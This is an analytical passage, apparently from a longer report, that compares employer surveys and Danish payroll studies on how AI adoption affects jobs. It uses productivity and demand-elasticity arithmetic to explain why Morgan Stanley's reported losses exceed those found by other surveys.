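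The survey could still miss jobs that companies never create because of AI. In March 2026 the bank observed that revenue growth has typically required a growing headcount and that AI is changing this (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Morgan Stanley sees AI jobs surge in 3 areas related to AI*). For example, a company whose sales grow by 10% might once have hired 50 more people to handle the extra work, but with AI it manages with its existing staff. It has cut no jobs and left no vacancies unfilled, so its net job change in the survey is zero, although it has 50 fewer jobs than it would have had without AI.

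## Why higher productivity can either cut or add jobs

The surveyed companies reported job losses and higher productivity in the same year, but the productivity gains alone don't explain the losses. When each employee produces more, a company needs fewer employees to produce the same amount, though it needs more if its sales grow faster than its productivity.

### Output, productivity and jobs

A company's employment equals its output divided by its output per worker:

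employment = output / productivity

Suppose a haulage company has 100 drivers who each deliver 10 loads a day, and better route planning raises that to 11. The company can now deliver the same 1,000 loads with 91 drivers, or 1,100 loads with all 100. It will hire more drivers only if it has orders for more than 1,100 loads a day.

Wave 1 companies reported 4% fewer jobs and 11.5% higher productivity. If the executives meant output per worker, AI changed output by a factor of

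0.96 × 1.115 = 1.07,

which is growth of about 7%. The same calculation gives about 4% for Wave 2. Without any growth in output, the Wave 1 productivity gain would have cost about 10% of jobs, so higher output prevented more than half of the potential losses.

Growth of 7% in one year because of AI is a lot for supermarkets and property companies, so the executives may have been thinking of particular tasks when they estimated productivity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most experiments in real workplaces find that AI raises productivity by 15–30% on the tasks studied, which is more than it adds to a whole job. If the 11.5% gain applied to only half of the work, output per worker rose by about 5% and total output by only about 1%. In the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*, Alex Bick also notes that people have tended to work less as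 they became more productive. If the executives meant output per hour and their staff worked shorter hours, output again grew by less than 7%.

A productivity gain does not show whether AI is helping workers or replacing them. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents an economic model in which more AI raises output per worker in both cases. A company raises its productivity if it dismisses a tenth of its staff and still produces nearly as much, or if it keeps everyone and produces more.

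### How customers respond to lower prices

Higher productivity can increase sales by making products cheaper. If wages are a company's only cost and do not change, a small productivity gain of *g* percent cuts the cost of each unit by about *g* percent. If the company passes the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls by about *g* percent.

How much more people then buy depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, *e*, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales rise by about *e* × *g*, but each worker also produces *g* percent more, so

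change in employment ≈ (*e* − 1) × *g*.

If *e* is below 1, jobs disappear. If it is above 1, the company hires. For a company with 1,000 employees and a productivity gain of 10%, the results are:

| *e* | Change in output | Employees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 909 |
| 0.5 | +5% | 953 |
| 1 | +10% | 1,000 |
| 2 | +21% | 1,100 |

The formula also works backwards, from the survey results to the elasticity. Logarithms make it accurate for larger changes:

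- Wave 1: *e* = 1 + ln 0.96 / ln 1.115 ≈ 0.6
- Wave 2: *e* = 1 + ln 0.95 / ln 1.096 ≈ 0.4

These values illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how customers behave. The same calculation gives about 0.2 for British companies in Wave 1 and 1.2 for American ones. British shoppers are surely not six times less sensitive to prices than Americans, so most of that difference must have other causes.

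Companies rarely cut prices by as much as productivity rises, because they may keep part of the saving as profit and wages are only one of their costs. If prices fall by only half as much, *e* has to exceed 2 before jobs increase, and the survey results imply values of about 1.3 and 0.9 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. At a supermarket chain where wages are a tenth of costs, an 11.5% productivity gain would lower prices by only about 1%. For output to grow by 7%, *e* would have to be above 6, which is hard to believe unless shoppers are switching from other supermarkets.

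The companies that sell AI may also take a share of the gains. An opinion piece in ThePrint describes a future in which a few suppliers dominate and charge according to the value of the labour that AI displaces, rather than the cost of computing. Employers would then save little, so they could not cut prices much to sell more.

Elasticity can also change as an industry matures. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Automation at first increased employment because demand was highly elastic. Once demand was satisfied, further productivity gains reduced employment. For example, people who own one set of clothes will buy much more when cloth gets cheaper, but this effect fades as their wardrobes fill.

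Groceries and cars are mature products, so Bessen's account would predict the low elasticity in Wave 1. The even lower value for Wave 2 is harder to explain, since one would expect people to find many new uses for cheaper software. Perhaps twelve months was too short for software companies to lower their prices and customers to respond.

### Displacement and reinstatement

AI takes over some tasks completely and leaves others to people, but the formula treats it as if it made every worker a little faster. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two opposing effects. *Displacement* occurs when machines take over tasks that people used to do, and *reinstatement* occurs when new tasks arise that people do better than machines. Lower costs and higher sales can also increase demand for labour in the tasks people still do, which economists call the productivity effect.

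Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment grew more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement accelerated, reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. So new tasks do not automatically appear as fast as old ones disappear.

The survey's categories match these effects only roughly. Eliminated jobs and jobs not backfilled mostly reflect displacement. New hires include both of the other effects. Hiring someone to check an AI system's output is reinstatement, while hiring an extra driver because lower prices brought in more orders is the productivity effect. Retrained employees who take on new tasks also reflect reinstatement, but the net job change excludes them.

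Automating a task does not necessarily eliminate a job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said ten years ago that people should stop training as radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign off reports. An ageing population also needs more scans, so output has grown for reasons unrelated to AI or prices.

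A company can cut jobs even if AI cannot do any of them completely. If AI takes over a fifth of the work of each of five clerks, the remaining work is enough for four people, so the company can cut one job and divide its remaining tasks among the other clerks. This is easier in a large office than in a small one, which may have only one clerk.

### One company and the whole economy

A company that uses AI may grow at the expense of its competitors. Suppose a town has two supermarkets with 1,000 employees each and equal sales. One adopts AI and, matching the average Wave 1 result, raises its sales by 7% and cuts its staff to 960. If residents buy no more groceries than before, the other supermarket loses 7% of its sales and needs only 930 employees. The town has lost 110 jobs, but a survey of AI adopters would count only 40 of them.

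Now suppose the second supermarket achieves the same productivity gain. Both return to their old sales, and each needs only about 897 employees. The first supermarket loses the extra sales that had protected some of its jobs. If much of the output growth in the survey came from sales taken from competitors, companies could cut more jobs as AI spreads, even if the technology does not improve.

Industrial robots provide good evidence of this effect. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examined 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015, of which 598 bought robots. Employment grew by 10.9% more at these companies than at similar ones without robots. But when a company's competitors adopted robots, its employment fell. Across the industry, the adopters' gains added 0.7% to employment and the effect on competitors subtracted 3.9%, a net loss of 3.2%.

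In the French study, companies with good prospects may have been more likely to buy robots, which would exaggerate the adopters' gains. The study's total also excludes jobs that higher productivity created in other industries. Still, the study weakens Morgan Stanley's argument that its 4% figure is a worst case, because the French companies without robots did worse than those with them.

Looking only at adopters can also make the losses seem too large, because other employers may hire the people who leave. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that large companies that adopted an AI coding assistant hired fewer beginners for coding jobs, but warns that total technical employment need not fall by the same amount. Customers who pay less for one product can also spend the difference on something else, which creates work in other industries. Alex Imas, an economist at the University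 of Chicago, expects automation to make human contact more valuable in what he calls the "relational sector", according to Chicago Booth's *AI Makes Labor Cheap And Human Touch More Valuable* (2026). That sector could eventually provide many jobs, but an invoice clerk cannot retrain as a nurse in a few months, and Bessen expects such moves between industries to be disruptive.

### Whether the economy adapts fast enough

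Seth Carpenter, the bank's global chief economist, was cautiously optimistic on Morgan Stanley's podcast on 1 May 2026. He said the economy could either produce the same output with less labour, as people who expect mass unemployment imagine, or produce much more with the labour it has. He thought the American data so far looked more like the second case, because output had grown faster in industries with high AI exposure while hours worked had not fallen much. By November, however, the bank had found that employment in AI-heavy industries was starting to shrink, according to Sina's *AI是引擎还是杀手？* (2026).

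Carpenter expects some job losses at companies that adopt AI, but he also expects other effects to offset them. Higher productivity raises incomes and wealth, people spend more, and companies create new roles. If unemployment rises anyway, central banks can stimulate the economy, and governments can support it through unemployment benefits and extra spending. He also notes that companies had built only about a quarter of the more than $3 trillion in data centres and related infrastructure expected between 2025 and 2028, which limits how fast AI can spread. He therefore expects any rise in unemployment to be small and short, "at least for the next couple of years".

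The main risk, in his view, is that AI destroys jobs faster than the economy creates them. For example, if AI eliminates 1% of jobs each year and the people who lose them take six months to find another, about 0.5% of workers are unemployed because of AI at any time. If it eliminates 4% a year and the search takes a year, the figure is 4%. Everyone eventually finds work in both cases, but the second would be a severe problem for the labour market.

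Carpenter's critics doubt that companies will need to hire many people as they grow. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley predicts AI won't let you retire early*, describes the bank's example of the spreadsheet, which reduced the need for bookkeeping clerks in the 1980s but led to new financial professions. He contrasts this with a speculative essay in which Citrini Research argues that companies could expand with largely automated workforces and have little reason to rehire. The spreadsheet created jobs because people still had to do the new analysis, so the example doesn't apply to AI if AI can do most of the new work too.

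A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) shows how this could happen. AI systems apply for the same jobs as 300 human workers at 25 companies, at 70% of the human wage. With an elasticity of 2, the companies expand from 250 positions to 312, but AI takes about a third of all positions and unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. The simple formula would predict more jobs for people because it assumes that people do the extra work. Unemployment hardly rises when the elasticity is 4 or more, so very strong growth in sales can still protect workers.

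In the same simulation, 94% of dismissed workers find another job at some point, yet fewer people have work at the end because AI fills many of the openings that people would otherwise have taken. When Fofanah makes dismissals too expensive, reduced hiring alone still causes about 40% of the original job losses. These results don't predict what will happen in real economies, since he chose the numbers for illustration and kept wages fixed. But they are a reason to take the jobs that surveyed companies left unfilled as seriously as the jobs they abolished.

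There is also reason to doubt that higher spending will save jobs, because dismissed workers are customers too (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026, *The AI Layoff Trap*). In one of the paper's examples, AI does a task for $30 that used to cost $100 in wages, so the company saves $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost pay through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. With ten equal competitors, the company that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss, so it goes ahead even when the industry as a whole would be better off if it did not.

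The size of this effect depends on the assumptions. Few people spend half their income on one industry's products, so the example makes more sense for consumer goods as a whole. The effect disappears if laid-off workers quickly find equally well-paid jobs. The paper tests six policies, including retraining and a basic income, and concludes that only a tax on automation would fully solve the problem. It does not test interest rate cuts, and Carpenter could reply that central banks would use them to make up for the lost spending. This would help if companies need people to meet the extra demand, but much less if they can meet it with more AI.

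## What other employer surveys found

Six other surveys have asked employers how AI changed the number of people they employ, and most found little or no effect so far. Where net job losses can be estimated from the answers, they are below 1%, compared with 4% and 5% in Morgan Stanley's two waves. Some surveys count jobs and others count companies, which makes some results look more alike or more different than they are, but a large gap remains after allowing for this.

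### Surveys that estimate the change in jobs

Yotzov and colleagues drew their nearly 6,000 executives from four standing panels run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. All four panels asked the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their identities and do not pay them. Their answers about ordinary hiring and sales have tracked official statistics for about ten years. That is a good reason to take their answers about AI seriously too, although judging how much of a change is due to AI is harder than counting staff.

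Each executive chose one of five answers about AI's effect on the company's employment over the past three years: a rise of more than 5%, a smaller rise, no effect, a smaller fall, or a fall of more than 5%. More than 90% chose no effect. To calculate an average, the researchers counted each large change as 7.5% and each small one as 2.5%. British companies averaged a loss of 0.14% and American companies a loss of 0.09%, while German companies averaged a gain of 0.07% and Australian companies a gain of 0.32%. The British companies in Wave 1 reported a net loss of 8% in a single year.

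Counting every large cut as 7.5% hides the size of the deepest cuts, but it cannot explain the British gap. About 11% of the British companies, or about 15% of those that use AI, reported any effect on employment, and some of these effects were gains. Even if all of them had been losses, each of these companies would have had to cut about half its workforce for British AI adopters to average an 8% loss.

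The same executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, cutting employment by an average of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries, and raising productivity by 1.4%. Those predictions imply output growth of about 0.8% over three years, whereas the Wave 1 figures imply 7% in one year. British executives expect the largest job losses, at 1.4%, up from 0.8% in early 2025. Those who expect cuts think about two thirds of the reduction will come from hiring fewer people. American employees who answered the same questions expect AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5%.

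In the paper's original abstract, from February 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues reported that "over 80%" of companies saw no impact. In the March revision they raised that share to nine in ten, while the average forecasts stayed the same. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and work, summarises a further revision from October. In that version 78% of companies use AI, up from 69% in March, and the net effect on jobs over the past three years is still close to zero. More than 40% of companies now expect AI to raise or lower their employment, compared with 37% in March. Executives also credit AI with 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or about 0.6% over three years, twice the March figure. The researchers planned to repeat their questions twice a year, so the revision probably includes newer answers. If it does, several more months of adoption raised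 the reported productivity gains without a visible loss of jobs.

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 American financial executives in late 2025, using finer answer bands and asking about single years. The paper's *AI Survey Appendix* classes 22.6% of the companies as large (at least 500 employees). Both large and smaller companies reported that AI had reduced their employment by a negligible 0.01% in 2025. For 2026, the large companies expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7%, while the smaller ones expected it to increase theirs by 0.08%.

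Weighted to match the American economy, these forecasts add up to a loss of about 502,000 jobs in 2026 (margin of error 262,000 to 741,000), just under 0.4% of the total. About three quarters of the expected losses are in finance and high-skill services, which resemble the banking, software and professional services companies in Wave 2. The financial executives' forecasts therefore give some support to the direction of that wave's larger net loss, but not its size.

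### Surveys that count companies

The US Census Bureau runs by far the largest of the six surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from about 117,000 businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. Only around 10% of the businesses contacted responded, so even this survey could miss a group with unusual experiences.

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the question, which asks how AI affected "this business's total employment" in the last six months. In response, 2.0% of businesses said AI had decreased their employment, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 95.7% reported no change. When the bureau asked the same question two years earlier, the figures were 2.6%, 2.8% and 94.6%.

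The bureau almost certainly asked this question only of businesses that use AI. Tabarrok puts AI use at the time of the earlier round at about 5% of businesses, yet 5.4% of the answers reported a change in employment. If every business had answered, practically every AI user would have hired or cut staff because of AI, which is not credible. If only AI users were asked, the 2% is a share of those users, and since 18% of businesses used AI in the later round, fewer than 0.4% of all American businesses had cut jobs because of it.

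The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked companies in New York and northern New Jersey about the six months to August 2026. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, describes the answers. Among service companies that use AI:

- 4% had laid off workers because of it, up from 1% a year earlier
- 15% had hired fewer people than they would have without it, up from 12%
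- 13% had hired more people because of it, about the same as before

No manufacturer reported layoffs or extra hiring due to AI, and only a handful had hired fewer people. Retraining was much more common than layoffs. Of these surveys, this one most closely resembles Morgan Stanley's because it separates layoffs, reduced hiring and new hiring. As in Morgan Stanley's survey, companies tended to shrink by leaving jobs unfilled, and nearly four times as many service companies held back on hiring as laid people off.

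S&P Global asked about AI in a special edition of its survey of purchasing managers in autumn 2025. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that the net balance of companies gaining and losing employees because of AI fell from zero for 2024 to −5 points for the twelve months before the survey, and was −8 among large companies. The report also gives −7 for manufacturers and −6 for service companies, which cannot average to −5, so differences of a point or two between groups deserve little weight.

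McKinsey's survey covers larger organisations. It ran in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, 36% of them from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14% of respondents at AI-using organisations said AI had contributed to a smaller workforce: 8% reported a fall of 3–10%, 4% a fall of 11–20%, and 2% a larger fall. Another 8% reported an increase, and two thirds reported little or no change.

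A year earlier, 32% of respondents had expected cuts, but far fewer reported them. The same gap appeared among the 552 people who took part in both years, so a change in who answered does not explain it. This year 39% expect cuts, and if these forecasts come true as often as the last ones, about 17% of respondents will report a smaller workforce in 2027. It also makes sense to discount the 0.7% job loss that executives predicted to Yotzov and colleagues, though their panels have a good record of forecasting ordinary changes in employment.

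### How the same ten companies produce different results

A share of companies, a balance of companies and a percentage of jobs can give conflicting impressions of the same events. Suppose ten companies with 1,000 employees between them use AI. The largest has 550 employees and cuts 60 jobs because of AI. The other nine have 50 each. Two of them hire five people each because of AI, and seven don't change their headcount.

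| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of companies that cut jobs | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Balance of companies | 20% hiring − 10% cutting | +10 points |
| Change in total jobs | (10 − 60) / 1,000 | −5% |
| Average change per company | (10% + 10% − 10.9%) / 10 | +0.9% |

The balance and the average change per company are both positive, even though one job in twenty has disappeared, because neither measure accounts for how many people each company employs. The balance can also be very negative when few jobs are lost. If each of the ten companies cut 1% of its jobs, the balance would be −100 points, but only 1% of jobs would be lost.

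S&P Global's −5 points and the −5% from Wave 2 measure different things. A balance of −5 points could accompany a loss of 0.1% of jobs or of 10%. Similarly, the Census result that slightly more businesses grew than shrank because of AI does not prove that AI added jobs.

The share of companies that cut jobs does, however, limit how large the average loss can be. If only 2% of AI adopters cut jobs in six months, the average loss across all adopters cannot exceed 2%, even if the companies that made cuts dismissed their entire staff. The New York figures set a similar limit on outright job cuts. The American companies in Wave 1 lost 17% of their jobs. If roughly half of these were abolished positions, as in the wave as a whole, they abolished about 8% in a year. In the New York region, 4% of AI-using service companies laid anyone off in six months. Even if a different 4% did so in the other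 half of the year, all of these companies would have had to dismiss their entire staff for the average loss to reach 8%. Companies can abolish some positions without layoffs by moving people to other work, and the two surveys cover different periods and industries. Still, the numbers are so far apart that the two groups of executives must differ greatly in their experience of AI or in how they answered.

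McKinsey's bands allow a rough conversion into jobs. With the midpoint of each range, and 25% for the highest band, the average loss from organisations that shrank is

0.08 × 6.5% + 0.04 × 15.5% + 0.02 × 25% = 1.6%.

If the 8% that grew did so by similar amounts, they offset a little more than half of the losses, leaving a net loss of about 0.7%. This estimate gives every respondent's organisation equal weight and treats "don't know" as no change. Morgan Stanley's Wave 1 figure of 4% is nearly six times as large. This is probably the best single comparison, because both surveys cover AI adopters over twelve months and include many sizeable companies.

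Country results show whether the surveys at least agree on where AI has cost the most jobs.

| Country | Morgan Stanley, Wave 1 (one year) | Yotzov and colleagues (three years) | De Lima and colleagues (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −8% of jobs | −0.14% of jobs | −6 points |
| Japan | −7% | not surveyed | about zero |
| Germany | −4% | +0.07% | −2 points |
| Australia | −4% | +0.32% | no figure |
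| United States | +2% | −0.09% | no figure |

British companies have the worst result in every column, so the British pattern does not depend on Morgan Stanley's method. There is less support for the rest of the ranking. Australian companies did best in one survey and lost jobs in the other, and the large Japanese loss does not appear in S&P Global's data. American companies gained jobs in Wave 1, whereas Yotzov and colleagues found a loss of 0.09%, which is too close to zero to count as a disagreement about direction.

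### Possible reasons for the gap

Morgan Stanley surveyed only AI adopters, while Yotzov and colleagues included companies that do not use AI, but this explains little of the gap between their results. About 71% of the British companies they surveyed used AI, so if the whole loss of 0.14% fell on those companies, they lost 0.2% of their jobs. The Census, New York Fed and McKinsey figures describe AI adopters, as Morgan Stanley's do. Morgan Stanley's choice of sectors also explains little of the gap. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, British transport and storage companies reported a loss of 0.4% over three years, one of the largest of any industry. European transportation companies in Morgan Stanley's Wave 1 reported a net loss of 3% in one year.

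How the executives came to take part may matter more. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of senior executives can attract many impostors, as many as 80% of respondents by one estimate. If AlphaWise recruited through a paid panel, some of its answers may have come from people who do not run companies. Genuine executives may also be more willing to answer questions about AI if it has changed their company a lot. The AlphaWise data contain no direct evidence of either problem, but both would help explain the gap.

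Morgan Stanley's own account suggests experience with AI as the explanation, since most of its companies had used the technology for more than two years. The New York Fed's figures can be used to test this. In its region, 25% of service companies used AI in 2024 and 61% in 2026, so at most about four in ten of the 2026 users could have had two years' experience. Even if all of the 2024 users continued and every layoff happened at one of them, only about 10% of these experienced users would have laid people off. The British results are similar. Among the British companies in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, AI use rose only from 61% in early 2025 to 71% at the end of the year, so most users were not new to AI, yet their average job loss was still close to zero.

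Company size affects the results. In S&P Global's survey, large companies expected a balance of −13 points for 2026, while medium-sized companies expected +2 and small ones +3. Baslandze and colleagues also found a negative figure for large companies and a positive one for smaller companies, and Yotzov and colleagues found that larger British companies expected greater losses. Morgan Stanley's finding that the smallest companies added jobs while much larger ones cut them therefore looks real. Tabarrok notes, however, that answers in the Census data were similar for businesses of all sizes.

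A survey with many large companies should therefore report greater losses than one with many small ones, but not by enough to explain the difference between these two surveys. In the survey of financial executives by Baslandze and colleagues, large companies expected to lose 0.7% of their jobs in 2026, so even a sample of only large companies would fall far short of Morgan Stanley's 4%. Large and smaller companies in that survey differed by less than one percentage point, while in Morgan Stanley's survey, companies with fewer than 49 employees and those with 501 to 1,000 differed by 19 points.

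The different periods covered also don't explain much of the difference between the surveys. Most of the year that Wave 1 covered falls within the three years that Yotzov and colleagues asked about, so a company that lost 8% of its jobs to AI in 2025 should have reported a large fall to them too. Six-month questions, like those of the Census Bureau and the New York Fed, capture fewer cuts than twelve-month ones, but even if their figures were doubled, most adopters would have no cuts.

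Some surveys suggest that losses have grown. The New York Fed's layoff figure rose from 1% to 4%, and S&P Global's balance fell from zero to −5. But in the Census survey, the share of AI users with decreases fell from 2.6% to 2.0% over two years. This may be only because many new users had not yet had time to reorganise. McKinsey's survey ended in June 2026, after both of Morgan Stanley's waves had come out, so older data cannot explain its lower result.

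The remaining difference is the wording of the questions, which may explain a good part of the gap. Both the Census Bureau and Yotzov and colleagues asked about AI's effect on total employment and offered "no effect" or "no change" as an answer. Morgan Stanley asked separately about eliminated jobs, jobs not backfilled and new hires. If a retailer replaced five clerks with software and hired five data specialists, its finance director would probably tell the Census Bureau that nothing had changed. In Morgan Stanley's survey, the same company would report five jobs eliminated and five new hires.

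The company's net job change would still be zero, so asking separate questions does not by itself produce a loss. But it leaves more room for error, since an executive who remembers the replaced clerks but forgets one of the specialists would report a net loss where there was none. Asking about three kinds of effects may also lead executives who had not thought of AI as affecting employment to start looking for effects.

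Baslandze and colleagues provide some evidence that the form of a question matters this much. When they asked an open question about which roles AI would replace, 44% of companies gave answers indicating some replacement. The same companies, on average, expected only a modest fall in employment from AI. Executives' estimates of productivity varied even more with the question. Asked directly, they said AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by 2.1% at large companies and 1.7% at smaller ones, but their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only about 0.6%. The researchers think some of the benefit had not yet reached revenue, which is plausible, but people may also give larger numbers when a question prompts them to think about AI's benefits.

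Morgan Stanley's productivity figures are also far above those of the other surveys. Its average gain of 11.5% in a year is more than five times what the financial executives reported when asked directly, and about forty times the 0.29% over three years in the March version of the paper by Yotzov and colleagues. Gloom about jobs alone would not explain such high productivity estimates, so something probably enlarged the executives' answers about both jobs and productivity. It could be the way AlphaWise asked its questions, or the companies it surveyed could be using AI much more intensively than others.

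### Companies that use AI intensively

The New York Fed's figures confirm that most AI adopters use the technology lightly. Among companies using AI, the median share of workers who used it was 17% in services and 7% in manufacturing. Three quarters of service companies described their investment in AI as minimal to modest, and about 5% called it a major strategic investment. Results from light users are a poor guide to companies that have rebuilt their operations around AI, so heavy users would make the fairest comparison with Morgan Stanley's sample.

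*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that businesses were more likely to report that AI had reduced their employment if they used it in more functions, such as marketing, IT and finance, or invested more in it for their operations. The number of tasks for which employees used AI, such as writing emails, had no significant link with job cuts once the researchers accounted for the other two measures.

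This supports Morgan Stanley's view that losses appear first where adoption has gone furthest. But it is a correlation, and companies already cutting costs may also be the ones that introduce AI widely. Businesses with broader use and more investment also performed better commercially, which makes it less likely that most of them were cutting jobs because they were in trouble. The result also doesn't show how large the losses were. If heavy users were three times as likely to cut jobs as the average adopter, 6% of them would have done so in six months.

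S&P Global's results are similar. De Lima and colleagues note that organisations with more than 10,000 employees are the most likely to have a documented AI strategy and dedicated staff to carry it out. They suggest that this helps large companies see where AI can be applied and plan their workforce accordingly, which could be one reason these companies expect more job losses. In McKinsey's survey, 54% of larger organisations are scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of smaller ones.

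Differences in how intensively companies use AI could account for much of the gap between Wave 1 and McKinsey's survey. Suppose heavy users lose 10% of their jobs to AI and light users lose none. An average loss of 4%, as in Wave 1, would then mean that 40% of the surveyed companies are heavy users, while the converted McKinsey figure of 0.7% would mean that 7% are. A sample of companies with more than two years' experience of AI could plausibly have a share of heavy users several times McKinsey's.

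This explanation works less well for Britain. The 0.2% job loss among British AI adopters in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues would mean that only 2% or 3% of them are heavy users, while the 8% loss in Morgan Stanley's Wave 1 would mean that 80% are. Morgan Stanley did not require companies to use AI intensively, so it is hard to believe that four in five of its British companies had reorganised so thoroughly. For them, at least, part of the reported loss probably comes from how the survey chose its respondents or asked its questions, or from cuts that had more to do with wage costs and weak demand than with AI.

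## What payroll records show about companies that adopt AI

Studies that count staff at companies that adopt AI, rather than surveying executives, disagree on whether adoption reduces employment. Danish wage records show that small adopters ended up with about 15% fewer staff than their earlier growth suggested. An American study found that small companies spending heavily on AI grew about 10% more than similar companies, and a study of 41 countries found that adopters had more senior staff but fewer junior staff. The researchers identified adopters in different ways and compared them with different companies, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

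### How the Danish study compares companies

Bonin and colleagues, economists at Denmark's central bank, published their study in September 2026. They used Statistics Denmark's survey of IT use to identify which companies use AI, and a national register of every wage payment in the country to track employment month by month. The EU's statistical office dropped its AI questions in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them, so the researchers can identify companies that first used AI in 2023. Those companies had almost three years to adjust their staff before the data end. According to an earlier presentation of the work, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), the sample covers more than 4,000 companies and about 750,000 workers, nearly a third of everyone employed at Danish companies with ten or more staff.

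Danish adopters are larger than other companies and employ more educated people, so a direct comparison of their employment would say little about AI. The researchers instead compared each company with its own earlier path:

1. They fitted a trend to each company's monthly employment in 2021 and 2022, after removing regular seasonal swings.
2. They extended that trend beyond January 2023, to show how many people the company would have employed if it had carried on as before.
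3. They measured how far actual employment departed from this path each month. They counted full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one.
4. They compared the departures of 2023 adopters with those of companies in the same narrow industry that reported no AI use.

Two invented companies show how this works.

| | AI adopter | Company without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in January 2023 | 40 | 40 |
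| Yearly growth in 2021 and 2022 | 5% | 2% |
| Own path for the end of 2025 | 46 | 42 |
| Actual staff at the end of 2025 | 39 | 40 |
| Departure from own path | −15% | −5% |

The adopter has 85% of the staff it would have had on its path, and the company without AI has 95%. The company without AI may have fallen short because the whole industry slowed down, so only the adopter's additional shortfall matters. Since 0.85 / 0.95 = 0.89, the adopter is 11% behind the other company relative to their paths, which is the average gap that Bonin and colleagues found by late 2025.

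The adopter in this example has lost only one of its 40 employees. Most of the gap is jobs it would have added if it had kept growing. The paper's cover summary describes the result as 11% lower employment growth, but the 11% refers to the number of staff. The summary could be misread as saying that a company grows by 4.5% a year instead of 5%, which would be a much smaller slowdown.

### What happened at the Danish adopters

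Until 2023, adopters and other companies followed their paths about equally closely. A gap then opened and widened fairly steadily to 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, which were about 15% behind, while larger adopters stayed on their paths.

Among small companies, the typical adopter grew clearly less than the typical company without AI, so a handful of failing companies did not cause this result. The fastest-growing small adopters did as well as the fastest-growing small companies without AI. The slowest-growing adopters seemed to do worse than their counterparts, but the estimates for them are too imprecise to be sure.

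The adopters hired fewer people but did not lose or dismiss more. By late 2025, their number of employees with less than two years' tenure was about a quarter below trend, and their workforces had become measurably older. A gap of this size can develop without a hiring freeze. If a fifth of a company's staff leave each year and it normally replaces them all, leaving about one vacancy in four unfilled would make its workforce about 15% smaller after three years.

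Employment was 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7% in other occupations. Large adopters moved jobs from exposed to less exposed occupations, although their total staff numbers did not fall. The slowdown was sharper among young, university-educated workers.

Wages at companies that adopted AI did not change relative to wages at other companies. Bonin and colleagues pointed out in June that their method could hardly have detected a change in the market rate for an occupation. If AI lowers accountants' pay at companies with and without AI alike, comparing the two groups would not reveal the drop.

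AI has not visibly hurt overall employment in Denmark, although 59% of companies now use it, according to *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026), an episode of Danmarks Nationalbank's podcast. The adopters that fell behind in hiring are small and employ too few people to affect the total. In Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), the central bank's governor, Signe Krogstrup, suggests that people who might have joined these companies found work elsewhere.

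Employment fell in the industries with the highest AI exposure, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the decline. The rest arose because these industries contain more companies that were shrinking regardless of AI. Anyone who looked only at industry totals could therefore attribute about four times too much of the decline to AI.

### Whether AI caused the Danish gap

Bonin and colleagues note that a company's AI use and its staffing may both follow from the same strategy, and they do not claim that AI use caused the changes in staffing. For example, an owner who has decided to stop expanding and run a leaner business might buy AI tools and hire less, but would have hired less even without them.

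The paths may also overstate how much adopters would have grown without AI. Companies that grow unusually fast for two years often slow down afterwards, and 2021 and 2022 were the years of recovery from the pandemic. If both companies in the table had stopped growing and still had 40 staff at the end of 2025, the adopter would be 13% below its path and the other company 5% below, a gap of about 9% that has nothing to do with AI. If adopters had been growing faster than other companies before 2023, part of the measured gap could be an ordinary slowdown like this. The close match before 2023 is only limited evidence against this, because the researchers fitted the paths to those years.

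In the June version, the researchers tested their result by giving more weight to companies without AI that resembled the adopters in size, working hours and pay. The gap grew from about 8% to about 14%, so differences in these characteristics had not produced it. But the test did not account for differences in earlier growth, so it does not rule them out as an explanation. The June slides also report a similar pattern when larger companies count for more, which is a little hard to reconcile with the September finding that large adopters continued on their existing trends.

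About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable for them. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign of honest answers, but it also raises a question about the result, because a small company that manages with 15% fewer people thanks to inexpensive software should normally have noticed a profit.

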